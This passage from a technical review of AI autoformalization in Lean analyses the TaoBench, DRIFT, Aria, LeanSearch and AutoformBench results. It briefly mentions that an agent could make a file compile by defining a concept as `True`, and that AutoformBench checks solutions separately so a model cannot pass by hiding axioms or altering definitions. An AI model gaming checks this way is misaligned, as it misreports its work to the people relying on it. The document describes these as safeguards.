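| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 74 | 109 | 23.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 56 | 106 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 62 | 104 | 28.0 |
| The same, without written reasoning | 128 | 57 | 82 | 16.7 |
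| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 33 | 75 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 78 | 97 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 69 | 91 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 71 | 105 | 22.7 |

The specialized provers lost an average of 26 percentage points when they had to use Tao's definitions, while the general models lost about 17. With eight attempts, GPT-5.1 solved more of Tao's versions than the best specialized prover did with 128, although it trailed on the Mathlib versions. Taylor and colleagues think the general models are better at using new information in a prompt, which fits these results.

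The gap is much larger when Tao's version adds many definitions. On the 35 exercises with no added definitions, the average success rates were almost equal, at 67.1% for Tao's versions and 68.1% for Mathlib's. On the 34 exercises with ten or more added definitions, the rates were 6.4% and 53.4%. The Mathlib versions of these exercises were also somewhat harder, but not nearly enough to explain the drop in success on Tao's versions.

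The 26-point average drop with unfamiliar definitions came mostly from set theory, where Tao builds sets from axioms in a way quite unlike Mathlib's. Set theory accounts for 64 of the 150 exercises and, calculated from the chapter results, about 83% of the total drop across the five specialized provers' results. Outside set theory, their average drop was only about 8 percentage points, so the overall average overstates the effect of unfamiliar definitions in most of the book. For the real numbers, these provers did slightly better with Tao's definitions, with 82 successes against 76.

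Taylor and colleagues also removed Tao's definitions from the prompt and left only the statement. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 74 solved exercises to 46, and Kimina-Prover from 33 to 30. The exercises that the provers still solved mostly needed no added definitions or used ones close to Mathlib's. Every score fell without the definitions, although the team says that explicit definitions can even be harmful. The provers therefore did use the definitions, though badly. About 23 of each prover's successes probably came from exercises with no added definitions. If so, removing the definitions roughly halved the average number of successes on the other exercises, from about 33 to 17.

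### New definitions or missing lemmas?

Mathlib has thousands of lemmas about its definitions, but the benchmark has hardly any about Tao's versions. The low scores could therefore reflect unfamiliar definitions, the extra work of proving basic lemmas, or both.

Backwards induction shows how the two can be confused. It states that if a property P holds for n, and P holds for m whenever it holds for m + 1, then P holds for every m ≤ n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none.

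In Tao's version, m ≤ n means that n = m + a for some natural number a. The obvious proof steps down from m + a to m, one number at a time. It needs two facts:

m + 0 = m

m + (a + 1) = (m + a) + 1

In Lean's standard natural numbers, both hold by definition, because addition is defined by recursion on the second number. Tao defines addition by recursion on the first, with 0 + m = m and (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, so a prover has to prove each fact by a separate induction. These proofs are easy, but a model that uses the standard definition will write steps that Lean rejects.

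A reader of Tao's book would already know both facts, because Tao proves them before the exercise. The benchmark includes only what the statement needs to compile in Lean, and Taylor and colleagues leave finding all the useful context to later work. Also supplying the earlier lemmas would show how much of the gap comes from the definitions alone.

Results from the scrambled game suggest that having lemmas available matters a lot. The game used unfamiliar names but gave models all the earlier theorems, and the reasoning models lost fairly little accuracy. The comparison is rough because the game's problems are simpler and most of the models are different.

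More library can also make a proof harder. The squeeze theorem says that if f ≤ g ≤ h and both f and h approach L at some point, then g does too. In Tao's version, f approaches L at x₀ if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |f(x) − L| < ε whenever x is in the domain and within δ of x₀. The proof is the one in most textbooks. Take a δ that works for f and another that works for h, and use the smaller. Then

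L − ε < f(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ h(x) < L + ε

and so g(x) is within ε of L. Mathlib states the same theorem with filters, a general way of describing what happens near a point. A proof has to turn the inequalities into statements that hold "eventually" near x₀ and then apply a general squeeze lemma. The arguments also come in a different order. Tao writes `Convergesto E f L x₀`, with the limit before the point, while Mathlib's `Tendsto` takes the function, then a filter for the point, then a filter for the limit.

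DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved Tao's version in 2 of 128 attempts and Mathlib's in none. That difference could easily be luck, so this example alone doesn't show that the textbook definition is easier. Together with the results for real numbers, though, it is a reason to doubt that Mathlib's form always helps. Mathlib's lemma shortens the proof for a prover that can use filters, but a prover that can't may do better working from first principles.

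### Translating between the two sets of definitions

Both experiments test proving. The process that produced TaoBench's Mathlib versions comes closest to a translation test, although it starts from Tao's Lean code rather than English.

Taylor and colleagues first asked GPT-5.1 to rewrite the exercises directly. About 60% of the results compiled, but far fewer had the right meaning. Most errors came from matching Tao's definitions to Mathlib's, where the model picked the wrong counterpart or used the right one in an unusual way. When it could search the web for Mathlib's documentation and examples, about 90% compiled. Since Mathlib stayed the same, the improvement suggests that many failures came from the model's unfamiliarity with the library. But the figures are rough and come from building the benchmark, not from a controlled comparison.

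The final process returned Lean's error messages to the model and then used GPT-5.1 again to judge whether the two versions were equivalent. The team recorded 79 compilation errors and 154 failed equivalence checks, all from 30 of the exercises. So even with documentation and compiler feedback, getting the meaning right took more attempts than getting valid Lean.

Human reviewers still found faults. The main text reports 33 corrected issues, while the appendix says 11 of the 150 translations needed correction, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two numbers. The appendix also classes 31 translations as nearly equivalent, because Tao's and Mathlib's definitions don't always match exactly. The team accepted these if they preserved the exercise's purpose and proof strategy. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means some of the pairs differ in more than their definitions.

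Extracting Tao's own versions of the definitions carried a similar risk. To make a file compile, a model could define "is a Cauchy sequence" as `True`, which would make every sequence count as Cauchy. The team therefore told its agent to copy the definitions from Tao's source and never to invent them.

### Stronger models

The strongest general models in these experiments are GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from 2025. Yuan and colleagues report that on MathAdv's 30 rewritten problems, the newer GPT-5.4 proved two only in their original form and one only in its rewritten form. Those three problems are far too few to show a difference between the two forms.

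The October 2026 results on FATE-X are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in a loop with Lean's error messages and a Mathlib search tool, proved at least 28 (74%) of the 38 problems whose definitions Mathlib lacked when the benchmark came out. Like Tao's exercises, these problems use new definitions with few lemmas about them, but the mathematics is much harder. Some of the definitions may have been added to Mathlib since, and TaoBench's provers didn't have the help of such a loop. Even so, a system this capable would very likely solve more than 6% of the exercises with ten or more of Tao's definitions.

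## Giving the translator the right library entries

When a translator can't reproduce how Mathlib expresses a concept, retrieval can supply the relevant library entries. In dependency retrieval, a search program predicts which entries a formal statement will use and adds them to the translator's prompt. Liu and colleagues defined the task in the paper that introduced BEq, the forerunner of BEq+.

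A statement often needs library entries that it doesn't resemble. For example, one exercise is to prove that a holomorphic (complex-differentiable) function on an open set is constant if its real part is constant. The formal version needs `Set`, Lean's general notion of a set. But a standard keyword search ranks `Set` below a theorem about holomorphic functions on complex manifolds, because that theorem shares more words with the exercise, even though it doesn't help in writing the formal statement.

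### How dependency retrieval works

The search has four steps:

1. An encoder, a small language model that turns text into a list of numbers, converts every library entry into a vector of length 1. This happens once, in advance. Liu and colleagues encoded 243,797 Mathlib entries.
2. The encoder converts the English statement into a vector of the same kind.
3. The program ranks the entries by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and the statement's.
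4. The translator receives the statement and the five highest-ranked entries.

An ordinary encoder is bad at finding the library entries a theorem needs, because it puts texts about similar things close together. Liu and colleagues therefore trained one on Mathlib. They recorded which entries each theorem uses and had a language model describe every entry in English, starting with the most basic definitions so that later descriptions could build on earlier ones. The encoder then learned to place each English theorem near the entries used in its formal version. Before this training, the encoder's top five results contained 1.9% of the entries that ProofNet's reference statements use; afterwards, they contained 35.5%.

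Even so, only about one in five of the entries passed to the translator was one the reference used. Passing 100 entries instead of five would have raised the share of the reference's entries that were found to 67.7%, but about 98 of the 100 would have been irrelevant.

### What perfect retrieval would be worth

To see how much a better search could help, Liu and colleagues also tried oracle retrieval, which gives the translator the entries that the reference answer uses. They tested it on ProofNet and on a new benchmark, ConNF. The 961 theorems in ConNF come from a Lean project that proves the consistency of New Foundations, a set theory proposed by the philosopher W. V. Quine. The project has its own definitions, which training on Mathlib alone doesn't cover.

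The translator was a model with 7 billion parameters, trained separately for each condition. Experts also read about 100 of the translations that Lean accepted in each condition, which gives an estimate of the true success rate. With one attempt per statement, the results were:

| Entries supplied | ProofNet, BEq | ProofNet, human estimate | ConNF, BEq | ConNF, human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
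| None | 11.5% | 16.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Top five from the search | 12.3% | 18.9% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Oracle | 23.3% | 31.8% | 44.9% | 46.6% |

On ProofNet, the real search achieved only a small part of the oracle's improvement. The oracle doubled the success rate by putting the right entries in the prompt, but about two thirds of the translations still failed.

Lean's error messages show which mistakes the oracle fixed. Without retrieval, invented names and similar mistakes caused 434 of 2,224 errors on ProofNet (20%) and 8,902 of 23,744 on ConNF (37%). The oracle removed 85% and 87% of these, respectively. Other errors, such as type mismatches, fell by only 34% on ProofNet and 60% on ConNF. Supplying the right entries therefore prevents most invented names, but most of the errors Lean catches on a library familiar to the model are of other kinds.

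### DRIFT, step by step

Zhang and colleagues built DRIFT ("decompose, retrieve, illustrate, then formalize theorems") to improve both the search and what the translator receives. One of their published examples, from ConNF, is about permutations, which rearrange the elements of a set, and partial permutations, which rearrange only some of them. The theorem is that inverting a permutation and then converting it to a partial permutation gives the same result as converting it first and then inverting it.

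In the decomposition step, a language model splits the statement into sub-queries, one for each concept, and guesses how Lean would write each one. For a number theory exercise, one sub-query describes a prime of the form 4t + 3, and the model guesses `Nat.Prime p` and `p % 4 = 3`. The guess doesn't have to be right, because it is used only to steer the search toward the right entry. The permutation theorem needs sub-queries about permutations, partial permutations, the conversion and the inverse.

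The program retrieves the closest library entry for each sub-query and drops duplicates. Here it found `Equiv.Perm`, `PartialPerm`, `Equiv.Perm.toPartialPerm`, `PartialPerm.symm` (the inverse) and `PartialPerm.toPartialEquiv`.

**Illustrate.** The program then looks for library theorems that use these entries. It picks them greedily, each time taking the theorem that covers the most entries not yet covered. If R is the set of retrieved entries, C the part of it already covered and P(t) the set of entries that theorem t uses, the next choice is the t that maximizes

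|P(t) ∩ (R \ C)|

Suppose the search found entries A to E. One theorem uses A, B and C, another uses A, B and D, and a third uses D and E. The program picks the theorem with A, B and C, and then the one with D and E, because the remaining theorem would add only D. If two theorems tie, the program takes the one whose English version is closer to the original statement. It stops after three theorems, or earlier if no theorem adds anything. On average, the chosen theorems cover about 75% of the retrieved entries. For the permutation theorem, they included

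```lean
theorem toPartialEquiv_symm :
    π.symm.toPartialEquiv = π.toPartialEquiv.symm
```

which also moves an inverse across a conversion.

**Formalize.** The translator receives the entries, the example theorems in both English and Lean, and the statement. Claude Opus 4 wrote

```lean
theorem Equiv.Perm.toPartialPerm_inv {α : Type u_1} (π : Equiv.Perm α) :
    (π⁻¹).toPartialPerm = (π.toPartialPerm).symm := by sorry
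```

which is correct. With the same entries but no example theorems, the model wrote `π.symm.toPartialPerm` on the left, and Lean rejected it. `π.symm` is also the inverse of π, but Lean treats the result as a general equivalence, while the library files this conversion under permutations.

Zhang and colleagues credit the example theorem with the success. They may be right, but the example uses `π.symm`, not `π⁻¹`, so the model may just have been luckier on that attempt. Results over whole benchmarks are better evidence.

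### Three test sets

Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on miniF2F, ProofNet and ConNF. ConNF's reference statements use 3.92 library entries on average, slightly more than ProofNet's and far more than miniF2F's. But ProofNet's entries come from Mathlib, while ConNF's come mostly from a library largely unfamiliar to the models.

The table gives BEq+ scores at pass@10. Goedel-V2-8B, a small open model trained for Lean, couldn't follow the instructions for splitting statements, so GPT-4.1 did that step for it.

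| Translator | Entries supplied | miniF2F | ProofNet | ConNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 28.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| | Liu and colleagues' search | 32.1% | 19.3% | 20.1% |
| | DRIFT | 29.0% | 21.9% | 62.3% |
| | Oracle | 30.4% | 27.5% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | None | 27.2% | 20.3% | 11.0% |
| | Liu and colleagues' search | 27.7% | 19.5% | 17.1% |
| | DRIFT | 24.6% | 20.6% | 54.2% |
| | Oracle | 28.1% | 27.5% | 55.2% |
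| Goedel-V2-8B | None | 93.3% | 55.1% | 10.9% |
| | Liu and colleagues' search | 26.7% | 53.5% | 17.0% |
| | DRIFT | 93.3% | 59.4% | 19.0% |
| | Oracle | 93.3% | 62.0% | 23.1% |

On miniF2F, the right library entries make little difference. GPT-4.1 got 68 of 224 problems right with the oracle, up from 63. With Liu and colleagues' search, which found only 7% of the needed entries, it got 72 right. Differences of a few problems are probably noise, since a poor search beat a perfect one.

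Extra entries can also distract a translator. When GPT-4.1 did the splitting, the reference used only 1.4% of the entries that DRIFT supplied for miniF2F. One problem asks for the expansion of (x + 3)(2x − 6). Without retrieval, Claude Opus 4 declared a real number x and translated the problem correctly. With DRIFT, it used an undeclared capital `X`, Mathlib's name for a polynomial's variable, and Lean rejected the statement. Skipping retrieval on exactly the problems where it hurt would have raised Claude Opus 4's single-attempt score from 32.6% with DRIFT alone to 35.3%.

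On ProofNet, the benefit depends on how much of the library the model already remembers. With the oracle, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both scored 103 of 374 exercises, up from 50 for GPT-4.1 and 76 for DeepSeek. With DRIFT, GPT-4.1 gained 32 exercises and DeepSeek only one.

Another experiment suggests that DeepSeek already knew many of the names. Zhang and colleagues gave each translator its own sub-queries but no library entries. DeepSeek's single-attempt score on ProofNet rose from 15.5% to 19.8%, slightly above its 18.2% with full DRIFT. GPT-4.1 rose from 9.4% to 13.6%, but reached 17.4% only with the library entries and examples. On ConNF, sub-queries alone did not help, and both models scored below 6%. Splitting up a statement can help a model recall a name, but only if the model has learned it.

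The searches are also still weak on ProofNet. DRIFT found about 34% of the needed entries with GPT-4.1 doing the splitting, the same as Liu and colleagues' simpler search. The paper reports that DRIFT nearly doubles a combined score for precision and recall, but that comparison is with Zhang and colleagues' own retriever, searching with the whole statement. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Autoformalization Using Direct Dependency Retrieval*, also criticize existing methods for finding too few of the right entries and too many wrong ones.

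The gains on ConNF are much larger. GPT-4.1 went from 6.8% to 58.9% with the oracle and 62.3% with DRIFT, which shows that a translator can use entries from an unfamiliar library very well.

However, ConNF is unusually easy to search. A language model wrote its English statements by describing the Lean code, and they often name the Lean objects. One statement names both the theorem `ConNF.Pretangle.ofCoe_inj` and the function `ConNF.Pretangle.ofCoe`, which a mathematician's paper would not do. The prompt also gives the translator the theorem's Lean name, which often contains part of the answer. DRIFT would probably score well below 62% on ordinary research papers.

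Goedel's figures are harder to interpret. With one attempt per ProofNet exercise, it scored 9.1% both without retrieval and with the oracle, but with ten attempts it scored 55.1% and 62.0%. If each attempt has an average chance of 9.1%, ten attempts should solve at most

1 − (1 − 0.091)¹⁰ ≈ 61%

of the exercises, and that only if all the exercises are equally hard. The one-attempt and ten-attempt scores therefore don't fit together well. Its fall on miniF2F from 93.3% to 26.7% with Liu and colleagues' search is also suspiciously large, since no other model dropped by anything similar. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to distraction, but a fault in the run could look the same.

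Goedel's results on ConNF are another example of how type-check rates can mislead. With DRIFT, the share of theorems for which Lean accepted at least one of ten attempts fell from 71.2% to 40.9%, while the share with a correct translation rose from 10.9% to 19.0%. Without retrieval, the model mostly wrote well-formed statements with the wrong meaning.

All of these translators date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have probably learned more of Mathlib, so retrieval may now help less on ProofNet. A model working with a library written after its training would still be in the same position as GPT-4.1 on ConNF.

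### Why examples matter

DRIFT can beat the oracle because the oracle supplies only the entries that appear in the reference statement and doesn't show how to use them.

For example, one ConNF theorem is that each near-litter, a kind of set in the project, has size κ. When the oracle supplied `ConNF.Params` and `Cardinal.mk`, which gives the size of a set, Claude Opus 4 instead wrote that the collection of all near-litters has size κ. The model stated the theorem correctly when given a library theorem that DRIFT had found about the size of a single litter set.

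In about 78% of the cases where DRIFT succeeded and the oracle failed, Lean rejected the oracle's statement, often because a namespace or type was missing. The definitions alone don't always show these requirements. For example, some theorems in the project need a general assumption called `ConNF.FOAAssumptions` that doesn't appear in the English.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of examples by removing parts of DRIFT. These are BEq+ scores with one attempt:

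| Supplied to the translator | ProofNet, GPT-4.1 | ProofNet, DeepSeek | ConNF, GPT-4.1 | ConNF, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4% | 15.5% | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| Entries found with the whole statement | 13.6% | 15.8% | 46.7% | 38.8% |
| Entries found with sub-queries | 14.2% | 15.2% | 35.9% | 29.3% |
| The same entries and example theorems | 17.4% | 18.2% | 54.8% | 46.7% |

Adding example theorems raised the scores by about 3 percentage points on ProofNet and 17 to 19 on ConNF. Without examples, splitting the statement into sub-queries lowered the scores on ConNF, although it found more of the needed entries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that searching with the whole statement tends to find closely related helper lemmas, which can serve as examples themselves. Sub-queries bring in a wider range of definitions, which the translator then needs help combining.

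The table also shows that about 80% of DRIFT's improvement over the earlier system on ConNF came from a retriever that coped better with an unfamiliar library. With Liu and colleagues' search, GPT-4.1 scored 15.2% with one attempt. Zhang and colleagues' retriever, given the same whole statement and no examples, raised that to 46.7%, and decomposition and examples together added the last 8 points. The new retriever found 32% of the needed entries, compared with 18% for the earlier one. That difference seems too small to produce such a large jump, and the paper doesn't explain it.

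Poiroux and colleagues found a similar benefit from examples using English that people wrote. Their benchmark RLM25 has 619 statements from six research-level Lean projects. Instead of searching, they gave each model the part of the project's file that comes before the statement and varied what they left in. The BEq+ scores were:

| Context from the file | Llama 3 8B | Llemma 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
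| None | 0.4% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Everything except theorems and proofs | 6.6% | 13.8% | 17.2% |
| Everything except proofs | 20.3% | 24.2% | 24.6% |
| Everything | 18.7% | 22.2% | 20.6% |

Definitions and other context made a large difference, and theorem statements added another 7 to 14 points. Including proofs made every model slightly worse. Part of the benefit comes from details that a search for definitions would miss, such as the file's open namespaces and declared variables. The earlier theorems in a file are likely to resemble the next one, so they may be unusually good examples.

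The best result here, 24.6%, is much lower than the ConNF scores. The models and projects differ, but the gap is another reason to doubt that ConNF's scores would carry over to ordinary research mathematics.

### Correcting for missed translations

BEq+ probably misses more correct translations on ProofNet than on ConNF, which matters for the comparison between them.

BEq+ sometimes fails to match a correct translation with the reference, even for simple problems. One miniF2F problem defines f(x) = x + 1 and g(x) = x² + 3 and asks for f(g(2)), which is 8. A DRIFT translation correctly defined both functions inside the statement, but BEq+ didn't match it with the reference. The original BEq similarly failed to match two statements of a ProofNet exercise on infinitely many primes, one saying that a type of primes is infinite and the other that a set of primes is infinite.

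Liu and colleagues had experts check BEq's verdicts, and the experts found that BEq had missed 27% to 33% of the correct translations on ProofNet but at most 4% on ConNF. The difference may arise because ConNF's English often contains the Lean names, which leaves little choice of wording in the translation.

On ProofNet, GPT-4.1's single-attempt score rises from 9.4% without retrieval to 20.3% with the oracle. BEq+ missed about half of the correct translations in Poiroux and colleagues' labeled pairs. If it did the same here, the true rates would be about 19% and 41%, and the oracle's benefit would be about 22 percentage points instead of 11. The benefit on ConNF, the unfamiliar library, is 44 points and needs little correction, so it would be about twice the ProofNet benefit instead of four times. Even after the correction, more than half of GPT-4.1's ProofNet translations would fail with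 the right entries in the prompt.

Faulty references could hide some further successes, and they also make the oracle supply the entries for the wrong statement.

BEq+ may also accept translations on ConNF that aren't equivalent to the reference. In one case, the reference states that two functions are equal, but the DRIFT translation that BEq+ accepted states that two partial equivalences are equal. This is a stronger claim because a partial equivalence also includes a domain and an inverse. Lean's simplifier, one of the BEq+ tactics, can use facts from the library, so it may have proved the stronger claim without using the reference. ConNF has many small facts of this kind. Human checkers found no false positives for BEq on ConNF, but they didn't check BEq+.

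### Aria: when the search finds nothing

DRIFT always returns the closest entry, even when the library has nothing suitable. Aria (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) writes a new definition when a search fails.

The agent first lists the concepts in a statement and looks up each one with LeanSearch. A language model checks the results and either picks the right definition or determines that Mathlib doesn't have it. If a definition is missing, the agent lists the concepts it depends on and searches for those, repeating the process until it reaches concepts that are in Mathlib. It then writes the missing definitions, starting with those that depend only on Mathlib, and uses Lean's error messages to repair each one.

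The paper's example is a theorem about Cohen–Macaulay modules, algebraic objects for which two measures, depth and dimension, are equal. The theorem is that if M is such a module over a ring R, then extending M to the polynomial ring R[x₁, …, xₙ] gives another one. The search found polynomial rings and dimension but not Cohen–Macaulay modules or depth. Mathlib does have regular sequences, so Aria used them to define depth, then defined Cohen–Macaulay modules, and then stated the theorem.

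However, the published statement is false. Lean needs a definition of how polynomials multiply elements of the extended module. Aria added this multiplication as a hypothesis instead of using the standard one, so the theorem covers every possible multiplication, and it fails for some of them. For example, if R and M are both a field k and there is one variable, the extended module is k[x], but a different multiplication on the same additive group turns it into k[x] ⊕ k, which isn't Cohen–Macaulay. Aria had a definition for every concept in the statement but combined them incorrectly.

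Aria's scores are nevertheless much higher than those of the systems it was compared with. A translation counts as correct if Lean accepts it and a language-model judge, AriaScorer, finds that it matches the English. AriaScorer splits the statement into assumptions and conclusions, looks up the Mathlib definition of every Lean term, and compares the parts one by one.

| | Aria | Best earlier system |
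|---|---|---|
| FATE-H | 71.0% | 43.0% |
| FATE-X | 44.0% | 24.0% |
| Conjectures in homological algebra | 42.9% | 0% |

On ProofNet, Lean accepted 91.6% of Aria's translations, and 68.5% also passed the judge. The 68.5% isn't comparable with DRIFT's 21.9%, because a language-model judge can accept wrong translations, as well as correct ones that BEq+ misses. Aria's FATE-X result is more striking, since the system in *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* produced well-formed statements for only 31% of the same problems. Many FATE-X problems needed definitions that Mathlib lacked, so Aria's ability to write them may account for part of its lead. Its repeated searches and repairs could also explain some of it.

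### Searching for proofs instead of statements

Two newer search systems have good reported results, but those results are for proofs. A proof may need lemmas that have no obvious connection to the statement being proved, so the search is harder in a different way.

*LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) cannot be factored over the integers when p is prime. A textbook would substitute x + 1 for x and apply Eisenstein's criterion. In Lean, showing that the expression is a cyclotomic polynomial is quicker, because Mathlib has a theorem that these are irreducible. This proof needs three lemmas from distant parts of the library, and the word "cyclotomic" doesn't appear in the problem.

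LeanSearch v2's reasoning mode sketches a proof in English and searches for a lemma to support each step. If the search finds nothing useful for a step, a language model revises the sketch and tries again, up to three times. On 69 research-level theorems, its top ten results contained 46.1% of the groups of lemmas that experts had marked as necessary, compared with 38.0% for the next-best system. In the paper's main proving comparison, the same prover solved 20% of problems with LeanSearch v2, 16% with the next-best search and 4% with no search.

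Those results mean that some search is far better than none, while the choice between good search engines matters less. Gao and colleagues also point out that a strong agent can make up for a weaker search engine by rewording its queries or proving the lemma on its own.

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, add the links between library entries. Their system, LeanGraphSearch, begins with an ordinary search and then follows the links from each result to the definitions and lemmas it uses. It ranks what it finds with a version of PageRank, the method that Google originally used for web pages. Leaving aside entries with no links, the calculation repeats

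pₖ₊₁ = r v + (1 − r) pₖ P

where v holds the scores from the ordinary search, P passes each entry's score on to the entries it uses, and r is the share that returns to the starting points at every step. An entry that many of the original results depend on ends up with a high score, even if it has no words in common with the query.

LeanGraphSearch returned the right entry in its top 100 results for 94.7% of 810 queries that each describe one Mathlib entry, up from 82.7% with LeanSearch v2. The gain was much smaller for whole proofs. For 42.8% of the 69 theorems, the top 20 results contained everything needed for at least one known proof, up from 39.1%, a difference of two or three theorems. In proving tests, LeanGraphSearch improved the pass rate by at most 10% over LeanSearch v2 and by as much as 40% over a prover with no search.

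The large gain on single entries could matter for translating statements too. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary searches often return a theorem about an object but miss the object's definition. The keyword search that ranked a theorem on complex manifolds above `Set` had the same kind of problem. Following the links can recover the missing definition, but Xu and colleagues tested only retrieval and proving, so it is unknown whether a translator would benefit.

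## When models build the missing library themselves

A search engine can only return what the library already has. Aria could also write a missing definition, and the agents of late 2026 write hundreds of lines of definitions and lemmas, run them through Lean and repair whatever fails. If they can do this reliably, a gap in Mathlib makes a formalization slower and more expensive but doesn't stop it.

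### 341 theorems beyond Mathlib

*AutoformBench*, from November 2026, tests this directly. Its 341 tasks come from 24 advanced sources, mostly MIT course notes, on subjects from probability to algebraic geometry. The team chose theorems that are missing from Mathlib but whose foundations it covers well enough for a model to make progress. Experts with at least PhD-level training wrote each formal statement and any definitions it needed, and other experts reviewed them.

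The model has to fill the "holes", the places where `sorry` stands in for a proof. Most tasks (230) have one hole, and the other 111 have a median of five. The model gets the textbook's proof. It can edit files, search Mathlib with Loogle, test pieces of Lean code and compile the whole solution until it has spent $200. It can add definitions and lemmas but can't change the statement. A separate program checks the result in a fresh copy of the task, so the model can't pass by hiding axioms or altering definitions.

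A theorem from Rammal and colleagues' 26-textbook project shows how the work divides. Let f give a real number for each string of n bits. For each set S of positions, the function `chi S` is 1 if the bits in those positions have an even sum and −1 if the sum is odd. The Fourier coefficient of f for S is the average of f times `chi S`. Parseval's equality states that the average of f² equals the sum of the squared coefficients. With one bit, f(0) = 3 and f(1) = 1, the average of f² is 5, the coefficients are 2 and 1, and 2² + 1² = 5. In Lean, with the notation slightly shortened, this is

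```lean
theorem parseval (f : (Fin n → ZMod 2) → ℝ) :
    innerProd f f = ∑ S, fourierCoeff f S ^ 2 := by
  rw [plancherel]; congr 1; funext S; ring
```

The proof takes one line because the file already defines `innerProd` and `fourierCoeff` and proves a more general equality called `plancherel`. The definitions and supporting lemmas take 153 lines. In AutoformBench, experts would have written the two definitions, because the statement uses them, and the model would have had to write most of the rest.

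The nine models got these results:

| Model | Tasks solved | Solved before first giving up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 269 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 211 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 184 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 141 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 138 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 146 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 150 |

The last column reflects a rule that a model generally had to use 10% of its budget before it could stop without a solution. DeepSeek and Gemini each solved about 40 tasks they had first tried to give up on.

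All nine models had the same version of Mathlib, so the difference between 150 and 281 solved tasks comes from the models. They mostly had trouble with the same tasks. All nine solved the same 129 tasks, none solved 59, and only Astra solved another 66. Other models solved only one task that Astra did not.

Of Astra's 281 solutions, 92.9% add new lemmas and 73.3% add new definitions. After removing abandoned attempts, the team found that 94.0% of the remaining proof code was in supporting declarations rather than in the proofs of the target theorems. A typical solution uses about 20 new lemmas and three new definitions.

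The 94.0% doesn't measure how much Mathlib lacks, because some of these lemmas, like Aleph's on PutnamBench, are probably useful only for one problem. The new definitions are a better sign of gaps in the library, although a proof can also need a definition that makes sense only in that proof.

Astra does better on more conventional problems than on AutoformBench, where it scored 82%. In October, Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), another test of formal proofs, listed it at 99%, at an average cost of $1.71 per problem, with four other systems at 100%. The gap between Astra's two scores fits the idea that theorems are harder to prove when the library lacks material they need, but the two sets of problems may differ in other ways too.

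### Does distance from Mathlib predict failure?

*AutoformBench* can't be used to answer this question because it doesn't measure how far each theorem is from Mathlib. An appendix on "proximity to Mathlib" counts the code that Astra added, but only for the tasks Astra solved.

The length of Astra's solutions is the closest substitute for a measure of how much library was missing. Fewer models solved the tasks with longer solutions (correlation −0.84). Missing library makes a solution longer, but so does a difficult argument or a model overlooking a lemma that Mathlib already has.

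The number of holes is an even weaker guide. On average, the models solved 66.4% of tasks with one hole and 32.5% of tasks with several. But a model has to fill every hole to solve a task, so the second rate would probably be lower even if both kinds of task were equally close to Mathlib.

Results by subject don't consistently match library coverage. Rammal and colleagues describe partial differential equations as one of the large gaps in Mathlib, yet Astra solved all eight tasks in that area, and even the weakest models solved six. Astra solved only 11 of the 27 tasks on elliptic curves, which Mathlib already defines. These results are weak evidence about whole subjects, because there were so few tasks and the team chose theorems that had some foundations in Mathlib.

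The textbook project has more data. Its agents, mostly running Claude Opus 4.6, had to write the statements as well as the proofs. They succeeded on 2,855 of 4,007 statements (71.3%), according to the project's own checks. The table shows five of the 26 books. The last two columns divide each book's total code and total price-weighted tokens by its number of successes.

| Book | Statements formalized | Lines of Lean per success | Tokens per success |
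|---|---|---|---|
| Real Analysis | 175 of 177 (99%) | 13 | 3 million |
| Introduction to PDEs | 86 of 105 (82%) | 241 | 35 million |
| Buildings | 44 of 74 (59%) | 1,109 | 465 million |
| Boolean Functions | 44 of 108 (41%) | 181 | 53 million |
| Lie Groups | 74 of 185 (40%) | 684 | 613 million |

A successful formalization in the Lie groups book took about 180 times as much computing as one in real analysis. Gaps in Mathlib are a likely reason, since it covers basic real analysis well and a proof that can cite its results may need only a few lines. Lie groups are also a harder subject, so the ratio doesn't measure coverage alone.

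However, the amount of new code is a poor predictor of failure. The book on buildings (geometric structures used to study groups) needed six times as much code per success as the book on Boolean functions, but the agents formalized a larger share of it. The team usually stopped work on a book when further successes became too expensive, so more computing might have turned some failures into successes.

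Rammal and colleagues rated each statement's closeness to Mathlib from 1 to 5, where 5 means the theorem is already in Mathlib and 1 means Mathlib lacks both the theorem and the specialized definitions it needs. But they published the ratings by book and didn't check whether statements with lower ratings failed more often. That comparison, made within each subject, would be much better evidence than anything in AutoformBench.

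They say that the hardest statements in most books often need material missing from Mathlib that the book doesn't develop in detail either. This seems plausible, and it means a model can sometimes get the missing theory from the book instead of the library. If neither has it, the model has to work it out or recall it from elsewhere.

### What the tools contribute

*AutoformBench* also removed the models' tools while leaving Mathlib unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 (70.9%) of the 230 tasks with one hole when it had tools, but six (2.6%) when it had to write the whole answer in a single response, with no tools or feedback. Gemini 3.7 Flash's total fell from 148 to three.

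This comparison changes many things at once, because the model loses its searches, Lean's error messages and the chance to revise. The team therefore removed the tools separately on a sample of 72 tasks, including some with several holes. The numbers of tasks solved were:

| Tools available | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
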